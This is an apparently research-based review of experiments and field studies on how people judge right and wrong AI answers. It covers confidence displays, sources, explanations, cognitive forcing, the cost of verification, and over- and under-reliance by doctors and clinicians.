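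Hedges in plain words are open to interpretation too. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, most participants thought the AI hedged because it couldn't answer the question properly. A few thought it was avoiding responsibility or trying to seem thoughtful.

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 American AI users in June 2025. Each person saw one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, calculating an acceleration, or dosing a blood pressure drug. Half of the answers contained serious errors, such as advice to water the plant every day or a starting dose five times too high. Some answers had no indicator, and others had a confidence label, a percentage, icons for sources, or a combination of sources and confident or doubtful wording. Both right and wrong answers were shown with high and low confidence.

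The confidence indicators made little difference. People who saw high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, and those who saw low confidence rated it at 3.62. Right answers also got 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the arbitrary confidence level affected ratings as much as the answer's correctness did. Most interviewees had preferred percentages to labels, but percentages produced the lowest trust in the experiment, by a small margin.

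When the researchers then told participants whether the answer was right, the differences between indicators disappeared. They conclude that accuracy matters far more to people than indicators do. But a confidence indicator is only useful to people who don't yet know whether the answer is right. The small effects before participants were told are more worrying, though they are hard to generalise from, because participants judged a single answer to a question they had not asked and had no chance to learn whether the indicator was reliable.

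Confidence did affect how much trust people lost after an error. Trust fell by 1.4 points on average when people learned that an answer was wrong, and rose by only 0.5 when they learned that it was right. People who had seen a high-confidence indicator lost more trust overall than those who had seen a low one. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that developers should prefer cautious indicators. This would protect people's trust in the product, but an indicator that is cautious about everything lowers reliance on right and wrong answers alike.

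With practice, people can learn to correct for a misleading confidence indicator. *Learning to Trust* (2026) found that participants adjusted to an AI's confidence signals over repeated trials. It modelled this using *baseline trust*, which is how far a person trusts the AI whatever confidence it shows, and *confidence sensitivity*, which is how strongly the person's trust changes with that confidence. After a confident error, a user may need to lower her baseline trust, raise her confidence sensitivity or learn to ignore the signal, and she can tell which only by seeing whether many answers turn out to be correct.

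## What helps people catch wrong answers?

The usefulness of a confidence display depends on how accurately the model estimates its own uncertainty. Developers can also give readers evidence to check an answer against, or make them stop and think before they accept it. These aids should help people accept fewer wrong answers without leading them to reject too many right ones. The acceptable number of rejected right answers depends on how often the model is right.

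### Explanations and sources

Chatbots usually explain their answers, and many also provide links. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of each. In August 2024 they asked 308 Americans hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw answers from a fictional model that was right half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, and Perplexity, an AI search engine, found the links.

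| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | 1.0 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 1.1 |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 1.3 |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 1.4 |

With no aid, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people got wrong in a trial. Explanations made people accept more of both right and wrong answers. Sources alone raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, but added about 20 seconds per question. People given both explanations and sources accepted the most right answers, but nearly as many wrong ones as people with no aid.

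People who saw sources alone got 53% of the questions right, compared with 48% for explanations alone. That ranking depends on the model's error rate. If people accepted answers at the same rates from a model that is right 90% of the time, they would get 69% right with sources alone, 72% with explanations alone and 74% with both. Explanations alone would overtake sources alone once the model was right about three times in four. These figures are rough because people might treat a better model differently. Still, an aid that looks harmful in an experiment where the model is often wrong could help in ordinary use.

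Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, the explanation for the Brazil question answered "yes" but put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which is just under half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to find and highlight contradictions. However, they had not planted the contradictions, so those three questions may have been easier for other reasons. None of the right answers came with a contradictory explanation, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions also make people less likely to accept right answers.

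### Links that nobody opens

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. People rejected 37% of wrong answers when they opened a link, 24% when they left the links closed, and 20% when there were no links. Opening links was also associated with better results when the model was right (82% compared with 75%) and with spending twice as long on the question. More careful people probably open more links, which would explain some of the difference. People who opened a link still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, although the sources were real and mostly accurate.

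Links can also make an answer more convincing even when nobody reads them. Some participants said that an answer with sources seemed more credible, and one called missing links "a red flag". Ding, Facciani and colleagues tested this in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025) by giving chatbot answers zero, one or five citations, some of which were random. Citations increased trust even when they were random, but trust was lower when people checked them. An irrelevant citation can therefore make a wrong answer more credible if nobody checks it.

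People read evidence much more often when it is in the same window as the AI's answer. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people review an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims; half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could click to open two pieces of evidence for each claim without leaving the window. 64% of them opened both pieces for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, a much wider gap than in the experiment with links.

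It is hard to know how much of this is due to the evidence, because every group had access to it. Participants could also avoid giving their own answer more easily than in most experiments, by choosing "Do more research."

The study was designed to test whether the type of explanation affects how often people use an AI's verdicts, and it found no detectable difference between three groups (p = 0.164). One group read why the AI had reached its verdict, another read why it was more or less certain, and the third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. Explanations did reduce the share of participants who opened all the evidence, from 83% without one to 55% and 57% in the two groups that had them. Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, and some participants judged the evidence by whether it contained statistics, which are easy to invent.

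### Arguments for both sides

An explanation normally argues only for the answer the model has given. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tried showing people the case against it as well. Eighty people, 16 in each group, judged claims that other people had written to fool readers. GPT-3.5, which got 78% of the claims right, wrote the explanations from passages in Wikipedia. This table shows how often participants judged the claims correctly:

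| | When GPT-3.5 was right | When GPT-3.5 was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | – |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | – |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

Explanations and passages led to almost the same overall accuracy (74% and 73%), and people took less than half as long with explanations. But when the explanation was wrong, people did worse than chance. Showing them arguments for both sides fixed this problem but lowered their accuracy by 14 points on the claims that GPT-3.5 had judged correctly. Because GPT-3.5 was right most of the time, the loss outweighed the gain. Based on the reported figures, overall accuracy works out to about 69% for people who read both sides, lower than for people who read one side.

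Reading both sides is difficult because a model can argue well for something false. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins, when he ranked fifth. GPT-3.5 defended the claim by simply asserting that he was third, and some participants believed it. In other cases, GPT-3.5 failed to argue for the wrong side and gave the same verdict twice, which participants used as a clue. A stronger model might not make that mistake, so reading both sides could become less helpful as models improve.

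Si and colleagues conclude that showing people an explanation along with the passages is no better than showing the passages alone. That conclusion seems too strong for groups of 16. By the same arithmetic, the group shown both had an overall accuracy of about 77%, the highest of the five groups, and a study this small could easily miss a real gain of a few points.

A newer experiment used a reasoning model. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which few of them could solve. DeepSeek-R1 had answered the problems, and half of the answers shown were wrong. There were 25 people in each group. The published figures imply these rates:

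| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judgements that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

People who read the model's full reasoning made as many correct judgements as people who read the two-sided arguments. Palod and colleagues' figures therefore don't support their conclusion that only the two-sided arguments really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The two-sided arguments led people to accept fewer wrong answers, which is better where errors do serious harm, while the full reasoning led them to accept more right ones. Each group made only about 200 judgements, so even the gap between 54% and 60% could be due to chance. The summaries, which are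 what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users, made little difference.

### A button for checking health claims

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether people would check an answer if checking took one click. They asked 477 people to try what was presented as a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared list and got a false answer, in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

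McVerry's report for Penn State describes an experiment in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when it was wrong. The researchers trace the effect to a common belief that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. A conversational style made people less likely to see the chatbot that way, and so less wary of it.

The assistant came in four versions: one with a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, one with a verification button that people had to press to continue, one with an optional verification button, and one with none of these. Pressing the button let people see whether evidence backed the answer. According to McVerry, the icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who pressed a button. Nearly half of the participants given the optional button pressed it.

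That rate is high compared with how often people clicked the links in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, though people who think they are testing a new product may check more than usual. An optional button also doesn't help the half who don't press it. A compulsory one would reach everybody, but people who had to press it on every answer might soon stop reading what it showed. Every answer in the button experiment was false, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement, and the experiment couldn't show whether the button would also make people doubt good advice.

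People who are free to check a chatbot's answers don't necessarily check the ones that need it. Yazan (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that people kept relying on a chatbot even though they could search the web or ask another chatbot. Whether they checked depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, and much less on the answer. Some people checked every answer, while others checked almost none. Consulting other AI sources predicted higher accuracy, but searching the web did not. The people who asked a second AI may already have been better at the task.

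Software can also direct people to the parts of an answer most worth checking. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that ranks the doubtful passages in a long answer by priority, explains what may be wrong and suggests what to do. The 18 people who tested it checked answers more efficiently and found the work less demanding than with a display that only marked the model's confidence. Such a tool seems more practical than asking people to check everything, but it can't help with errors it doesn't flag, and 18 people are too few to show how large the benefit is.

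### Answering first or waiting

*Cognitive forcing* interrupts a quick decision so that a person has to think about it. Doctors use it when they pause before settling on a diagnosis or go through a checklist. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice. Its 199 participants saw photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time, suggested replacements and explained them.

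Some participants saw the advice immediately. Others had to decide first and could then change their minds, or had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, or had to click to see it. The researchers grouped these three forms of forcing together for their main comparison, and later found no significant differences among them. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace:

| | All meals | Meals on which the AI was wrong |
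|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Advice shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Forcing lowered the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%, but they still did much worse on meals where the AI was wrong than people who had no AI. Their overall score barely changed, so they must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The averages imply a fall from about 72% to 67%. With an AI that made fewer errors, forcing might have lowered the overall score.

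Buçinca and colleagues also report that people liked the most effective designs least, but the evidence for this is mixed. Participants who trusted and liked the system more did worse when it was wrong, and people found the forcing designs more complex. But they didn't find the task more demanding with those designs, and the differences in average trust and liking between forcing and immediate advice could be due to chance.

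The researchers worried that forcing would mainly help people who enjoy thinking hard. Those people gained 21 points at spotting the right ingredient despite wrong advice, and the rest gained 17. The gap was clearer when people also had to choose the best replacement, because only those who enjoy thinking hard improved significantly.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested cognitive forcing on AI-assisted writing. Many AI tools now list the steps they intend to take, and users can accept a bad plan without checking it as easily as they can a bad answer. The 214 participants reviewed a plan and the draft that came with it. Before deciding whether the draft was ready, some had to identify hidden assumptions in the plan, some had to consider how the result would change if one step were different, some did both,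 and some did neither.

Looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, and it didn't make the task feel harder. Adding the "what if" exercise was no better than looking for assumptions alone, and may have been worse. But people thought the "what if" exercise was more helpful, so a company that chose between the two by asking its users would probably pick the less effective one.

### When the model asks the questions

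Chatbots increasingly ask clarifying questions before they answer. These questions can help a model give a more suitable answer, but they can also make people less careful. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person received three answers, and the researchers had planted a recommendation in two of them that broke one of the stated requirements.

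| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right answers unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted wrong answers unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

The questions increased acceptance of right and wrong answers by about the same amount, so people got neither better nor worse at telling them apart. Some of the increase was reasonable, because the answers now matched people's preferences and fewer people asked for changes based on taste.

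But the planted errors did not depend on the user's taste. In the smart lock task, for example, the chatbot might ask whether the user wanted to install the lock herself, then recommend one that she could install but that took two weeks to arrive, when the instructions said one week. People accepted 60% of the answers with an error in a part they had been asked about, compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere. They may have felt that installation was settled because they had discussed it.

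People felt better understood and felt less need to double-check, but their general trust in the assistant did not change detectably, so a trust questionnaire would not have shown the effect.

Even when participants later said they had noticed an error, they left the faulty paragraph unchanged 24% of the time. These errors were relatively easy to find, because people only had to compare the answer with a short list of requirements. In a pilot with 21 people, six spotted an error of this kind, and only one spotted a factual error that required checking the sources.

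### Does training help?

Teaching people about AI could help with every answer they read, without adding work at the moment of decision. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) tested a short workshop for middle-school students who used a language model for science problems. Students who had taken the workshop accepted fewer vague prompts and asked more follow-up questions than other students. But they were only slightly better at telling a vague prompt from a clear one, and the difference may have been due to chance. The workshop seems to have made students more likely to act on problems they noticed, but it did much less to help them notice problems.

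*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes a more unusual lesson, in which American adults played the part of a language model being trained. Afterwards they rated their own AI literacy more than half a standard deviation higher than a control group rated theirs. Trust in AI fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them, possibly because both had learned about AI's limitations. People can evidently become more wary without this lesson, and higher self-ratings are weak evidence of better judgement.

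Prior knowledge may affect what people get from a warning. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, information about the risks of using language models for health questions lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations, but it didn't make participants more confident overall about when to rely on AI. Those who scored well on a test of AI literacy became more confident in their decisions, while those who scored badly lost more trust and gained no confidence. The information may have given the low scorers a reason to avoid the tool without helping them use it.

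The experiment measured how sure people felt, which may differ from how well they chose. In the logic test by Fernandes and colleagues, people who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more than the others.

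## Do the laboratory findings hold in everyday and professional use?

Many of the experiments gave people a model that was wrong half the time, which few would keep using at home or at work. Researchers do this because errors from a more accurate model are harder to study. With a model that is right 97% of the time, a participant would see only about one error in every 33 answers, so a study of how people treat errors would need far more participants. But the results show only how people respond to a wrong answer, not how often they would encounter one in ordinary use.

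### What changes outside the laboratory

How people respond to a wrong answer depends on the setting. Most participants in the laboratory studies had no special knowledge of the subject. Some had only the model's text to go on, as in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, whereas a chatbot user can check other sources. A mistake usually cost participants a few cents or nothing. Someone choosing a medicine has much more reason to check, and a specialist is more likely to notice the error.

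Other differences probably make people more careful in experiments than at home. Asking participants to judge every answer reminds them that answers can be wrong. Participants are also using an unfamiliar system, while a daily user may already have received hundreds of good answers from theirs. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users, who said they checked less when they were short of time or when little was at stake. One had checked an AI's work at first and then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

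The experiments also used older models. Newer ones get most of the film questions right, and METR's finding that AI slowed developers down no longer describes current tools. The way people respond to wrong answers may change more slowly than the models' error rates.

### When checking is worth the time

Checking an answer pays if

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss from the error > cost of checking

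Suppose a user loses 60 minutes to each undetected error, a check takes 2 minutes, and checking catches 80% of errors. Each check then saves 24 minutes on average (0.5 × 0.8 × 60) if the model is wrong half the time, but only 1.4 minutes if it is wrong 3% of the time. Checking saves more time than it takes only when the error rate is above about 4.2%.

| Model's error rate | Average time a check saves | Is a 2-minute check worth it? | Errors left in 100 answers |
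|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24 minutes | Yes | 10 |
| 10% | 4.8 minutes | Yes | 2 |
| 5% | 2.4 minutes | Yes | 1 |
| 4% | 1.9 minutes | No | 4 |
| 3% | 1.4 minutes | No | 3 |

The last column assumes that the user checks every answer when checking saves time overall and none when it doesn't. A model that is wrong 4% of the time then leaves twice as many errors in the finished work as one that is wrong 10% of the time. The user is still better off with the more accurate model, because errors and checks together take her 2.4 minutes per answer instead of 3.2. Accepting answers unchecked can therefore be sensible, and a measure that counts every accepted error as over-reliance doesn't distinguish this from carelessness.

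Whether an answer is worth checking depends heavily on how much time an error would waste. If an error would waste ten hours, checking saves time on average whenever the error rate is above 0.4%. Users rarely know the error rate, so an occasional check is worth more than the formula implies, because it also helps them estimate that rate.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, work out a fuller version in which a worker who catches an error has to redo the task and may fail. The benefit of catching the error is then

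loss from the error × worker's own success rate − cost of redoing the task

If redoing the task takes 15 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, catching a 60-minute error saves only 39 minutes on average, and the break-even error rate rises from 4.2% to 6.4%.

Huang and colleagues' main point is that workers and employers can have different interests. If a worker loses 30 minutes to an error and her employer loses ten hours, then at an error rate of 3% a check saves her 0.7 minutes on average and the employer 14.4 minutes. She will skip it even if she knows exactly how reliable the language model is. In their theoretical model, a tiny difference in workers' ability to spot errors can also separate those who check from those who hand over the task without checking the result. They prove that this can happen without any psychological bias, but they don't show how often it does.

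*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of producing work with AI is falling faster than the cost of verifying it, so for some tasks verification will stop being worthwhile even where it is still possible.

### Why rare errors are hard to catch

The calculation assumed that the user always has an 80% chance of catching an error. In practice, the chance probably falls as errors become rarer. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) cites research showing that people who monitor for rare signals miss a larger share of them as the signals become rarer and the monitoring goes on longer. If the chance of catching an error dropped to 50%, the error rate would have to be above 6.7% for a check to be worthwhile.

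Checking a few claims in a long document is also less informative than it seems. In a case equivalent to one in *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026), half of all AI-written reports contain no false claims, and the other half contain two. A reader checks some claims at random, makes no mistakes in checking, and finds nothing false. To be at least 80% sure that the whole report is correct, she has to check 5 claims in a report of 10, and 40 in a report of 80. Checking only 5 of the 80 should raise her confidence from 50% to just 53%.

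Professional testers have a similar problem. *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves that as a model's errors become rarer, testers need many more answers to verify that its confidence is well calibrated. If the allowed margin of error shrinks in proportion to the model's error rate, halving that rate roughly quadruples the minimum number of answers.

### Failures in real conversations

Records of real conversations contain people's own questions and no planted errors, but researchers have to infer from the text whether something went wrong. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. Claude found some kind of failure in 63% of them. In 79% of the conversations with a failure, the user gave no clear sign that anything was wrong.

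The number of invisible failures overstates how often people over-relied on the model. The most common type was the "walkaway", in which the user stops writing before getting what they wanted, and someone who gives up on a bad answer hasn't relied on it. The type closest to over-reliance is the "confidence trap", in which the user accepts a confident wrong answer. Most of the conversations also had only one message from the user, which left little room for a complaint. In conversations with several user messages, about half of the failures were invisible.

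To see whether newer models fail in the same way, Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. The drop is good news, but Opus 4.6 graded its own answers along with others and may miss the mistakes it makes. We can learn very little from the invisibility, because the people who wrote the requests never saw the new answers and so couldn't object to them.

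### Do skilled users notice more?

The same researchers then compared users by their skill with AI, which they call "AI fluency" (a different thing from the fluency of a text). Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, sampled about 27,000 ChatGPT conversations from May 2023 to July 2025 and again used AI models as labellers. These are the results after they set aside two large groups of unusual conversations:

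| | Least skilled users | Most skilled users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Share of those failures that were invisible | 86% | 22% |
| Conversations with an invisible failure | 21% | 14% |

The last row follows from the other two. Novices had more failures that looked like successes, but the difference is much smaller as a share of all conversations than as a share of failures. Skilled users failed more often partly because they attempted harder tasks, with an average complexity of 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.5 for novices. When the researchers adjusted for task complexity and conversation length, greater skill predicted more success.

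Potts and Sudhof advise people to engage actively instead of accepting the answers they get. This is probably good advice, but the study supports it less strongly than it appears to. The study used a model to label users' skill from their conversations, and passive acceptance was the strongest sign of low skill. A user who objects to an error therefore looks more skilled and also makes the failure visible, so skill and visible failures are connected partly by definition. The records also don't show what users did with the answers afterwards.

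*Signals, Evidence, and Context* found that users visibly questioned 28.7% of checkable answers, but that the rate varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five checkable answers, users questioned over 70% of them. These conversations were more common in technical help (14%) than in writing (5%), perhaps because code that doesn't run gives the user something to object to.

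Hedges and sources changed people's behaviour in some experiments but play a smaller part in these records. The ratio of checking to accepting was only about 10% higher when an answer contained uncertain wording. Nearly a third of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% included a web address. Exporting the conversations may have removed some links.

Polished outputs may get less scrutiny than ordinary answers. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* reports that users were 3.1 percentage points less likely to question Claude's reasoning when it produced something like an app or a document. According to The Decoder, they were also 3.7 points less likely to check facts. These differences are small, and the chats don't record whether people tested an app by using it.

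Following the same community over time could show whether people get better at judging AI answers. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed people at a German institute three times in six months. Daily AI use rose from 52% to 96% of respondents. In the last survey, 48% solved the hardest of four mathematics problems, and belief that the answer was right exceeded accuracy by about 35 percentage points. The study can't show that using AI caused the overconfidence, because it had no comparison group and each survey included only 21 to 36 people, some of them new each time.

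### When a good model doesn't help its user

A model can also answer correctly on its own without helping its users. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to useful medical interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked what condition might be involved and what kind of care to seek. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever source they liked. The models on their own named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right kind of care in 56.3%. People using the models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right kind of care in less than 44.2%, no better than the other group.

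This gap arose in the conversations between participants and models. Participants often left out symptoms that the models needed to know about, and sometimes a model mentioned a relevant condition that the participant didn't include in the final answer. The second mistake is closer to under-reliance. Over-reliance can't explain most of the gap, since people who simply passed on what the models produced when working alone would have done much better. The participants were acting out scenarios and the models date from 2024, so a newer model that asks better questions might narrow the gap. But the trial is a strong reason not to use a model's exam score to predict how well its users will do.

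### Programmers who could inspect the work

People who have relevant skills and can test an answer should judge it better than people who can only read it. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 people who knew at least basic Python completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants could read the code, run it and ask the agent about it, and they knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

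Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a result (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Those who considered themselves advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners fixed 17%, though each group had only six or seven people. Programming knowledge seems to have helped more than experience with AI agents, which made no detectable difference.

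Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time presumably went on fixing the code, so this doesn't prove that looking longer would have revealed the other defects. A visible failure seems to have made people alert only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so this pattern needs a larger test.

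This was still a laboratory study, and the agent's first attempt was wrong in four of six tasks, but it shows that people can miss errors even when they have the means to find them. Participants did better in the second round (51%, up from 28%) after seeing how their first solutions had done.

### Doctors answering test questions

Doctors have the expertise that most participants lacked, but a good model can still outperform a doctor who uses it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials. In the first, GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although it did well by itself. In the other two, AI improved doctors' performance, but doctors working with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone.

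Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, looked more closely at which advice doctors take. Forty-six doctors in dermatology each answered 16 questions and could change their answers after seeing a model's answer with its sources. The model was Llama-4 Scout, with a search tool for medical literature. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

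The doctors took the right advice in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong, and resisted the wrong advice in 64.6% of the cases where they had been right. These two ratios, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed, add up to 1.29, compared with about 1 for the people who judged hotel reviews. So the doctors were much better at choosing when to change their minds.

The doctors' more common mistake was under-reliance. The published counts imply that they kept a wrong answer despite correct advice 61 times, and switched from a correct answer to the model's wrong one 17 times. The model was right in 87.5% of the cases, so the doctors' final score would have been higher if they had always followed it.

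The doctors also rated whether each source supported the model's answer, and the results differed sharply with their ratings:

| | Took right advice when wrong at first | Resisted wrong advice when right at first |
|---|---|---|
| At least one source seemed to support the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| No source seemed to support it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

A source that seems to support a wrong answer may be enough to mislead an expert. But a doctor who already found the answer convincing may also have judged its sources more generously, so the table can't show that the sources caused the change of mind. Sources were still a useful guide overall, because the model was right more often when they seemed to support its answer.

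### Clinics in Kenya

The best field evidence comes from 16 clinics in Kenya, where a model built into the patient records system comments on the notes of clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), doctors reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The model made a harmful recommendation in 115 of them (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. In 118 other cases, the final notes fully removed a risk found in the officer's first draft.

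The officers kept 67 of 115 harmful recommendations, which suggests serious over-reliance. But the published summary doesn't make clear how many of these they would have written down without the model. If an officer independently chose the same wrong drug as the model, the model didn't cause the error.

A later trial in the same clinics suggests the opposite. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without a system based on GPT-4o, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the system had raised a red alert about the officer's notes. They judged 91.8% of its advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but officers followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. In 71.6% of the cases, the experts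 considered the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified.

This looks like under-reliance, though partly following advice can be right when the advice is mostly, but not entirely, appropriate. The two studies are compatible because they selected different cases. A red alert flags an apparent problem in what the officer has written, so accepting it means admitting a mistake in the middle of an 11-minute consultation. The earlier study looked at harmful recommendations of any kind, some of which may have agreed with what the officer already thought.

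The system improved the officers' notes and treatment plans, but it did not significantly change how often treatment failed within 14 days (2.2% of patients with AI and 2.0% without). After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the estimate favoured the AI group but was also compatible with no effect. Treatment rarely failed in either group, so the trial could easily have missed a small benefit. The system might have helped more if officers had followed more of its good advice, but the trial didn't test this.

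Both Kenyan studies and the dermatology study used models that were well behind the best by late 2026. A stronger model would presumably give less harmful advice, so rejecting its advice would do more harm than following it. None of these studies observed professionals doing their normal work with the leading models of 2026, so it is unknown whether professionals have begun to trust these models more, and whether they still catch the few errors that remain.
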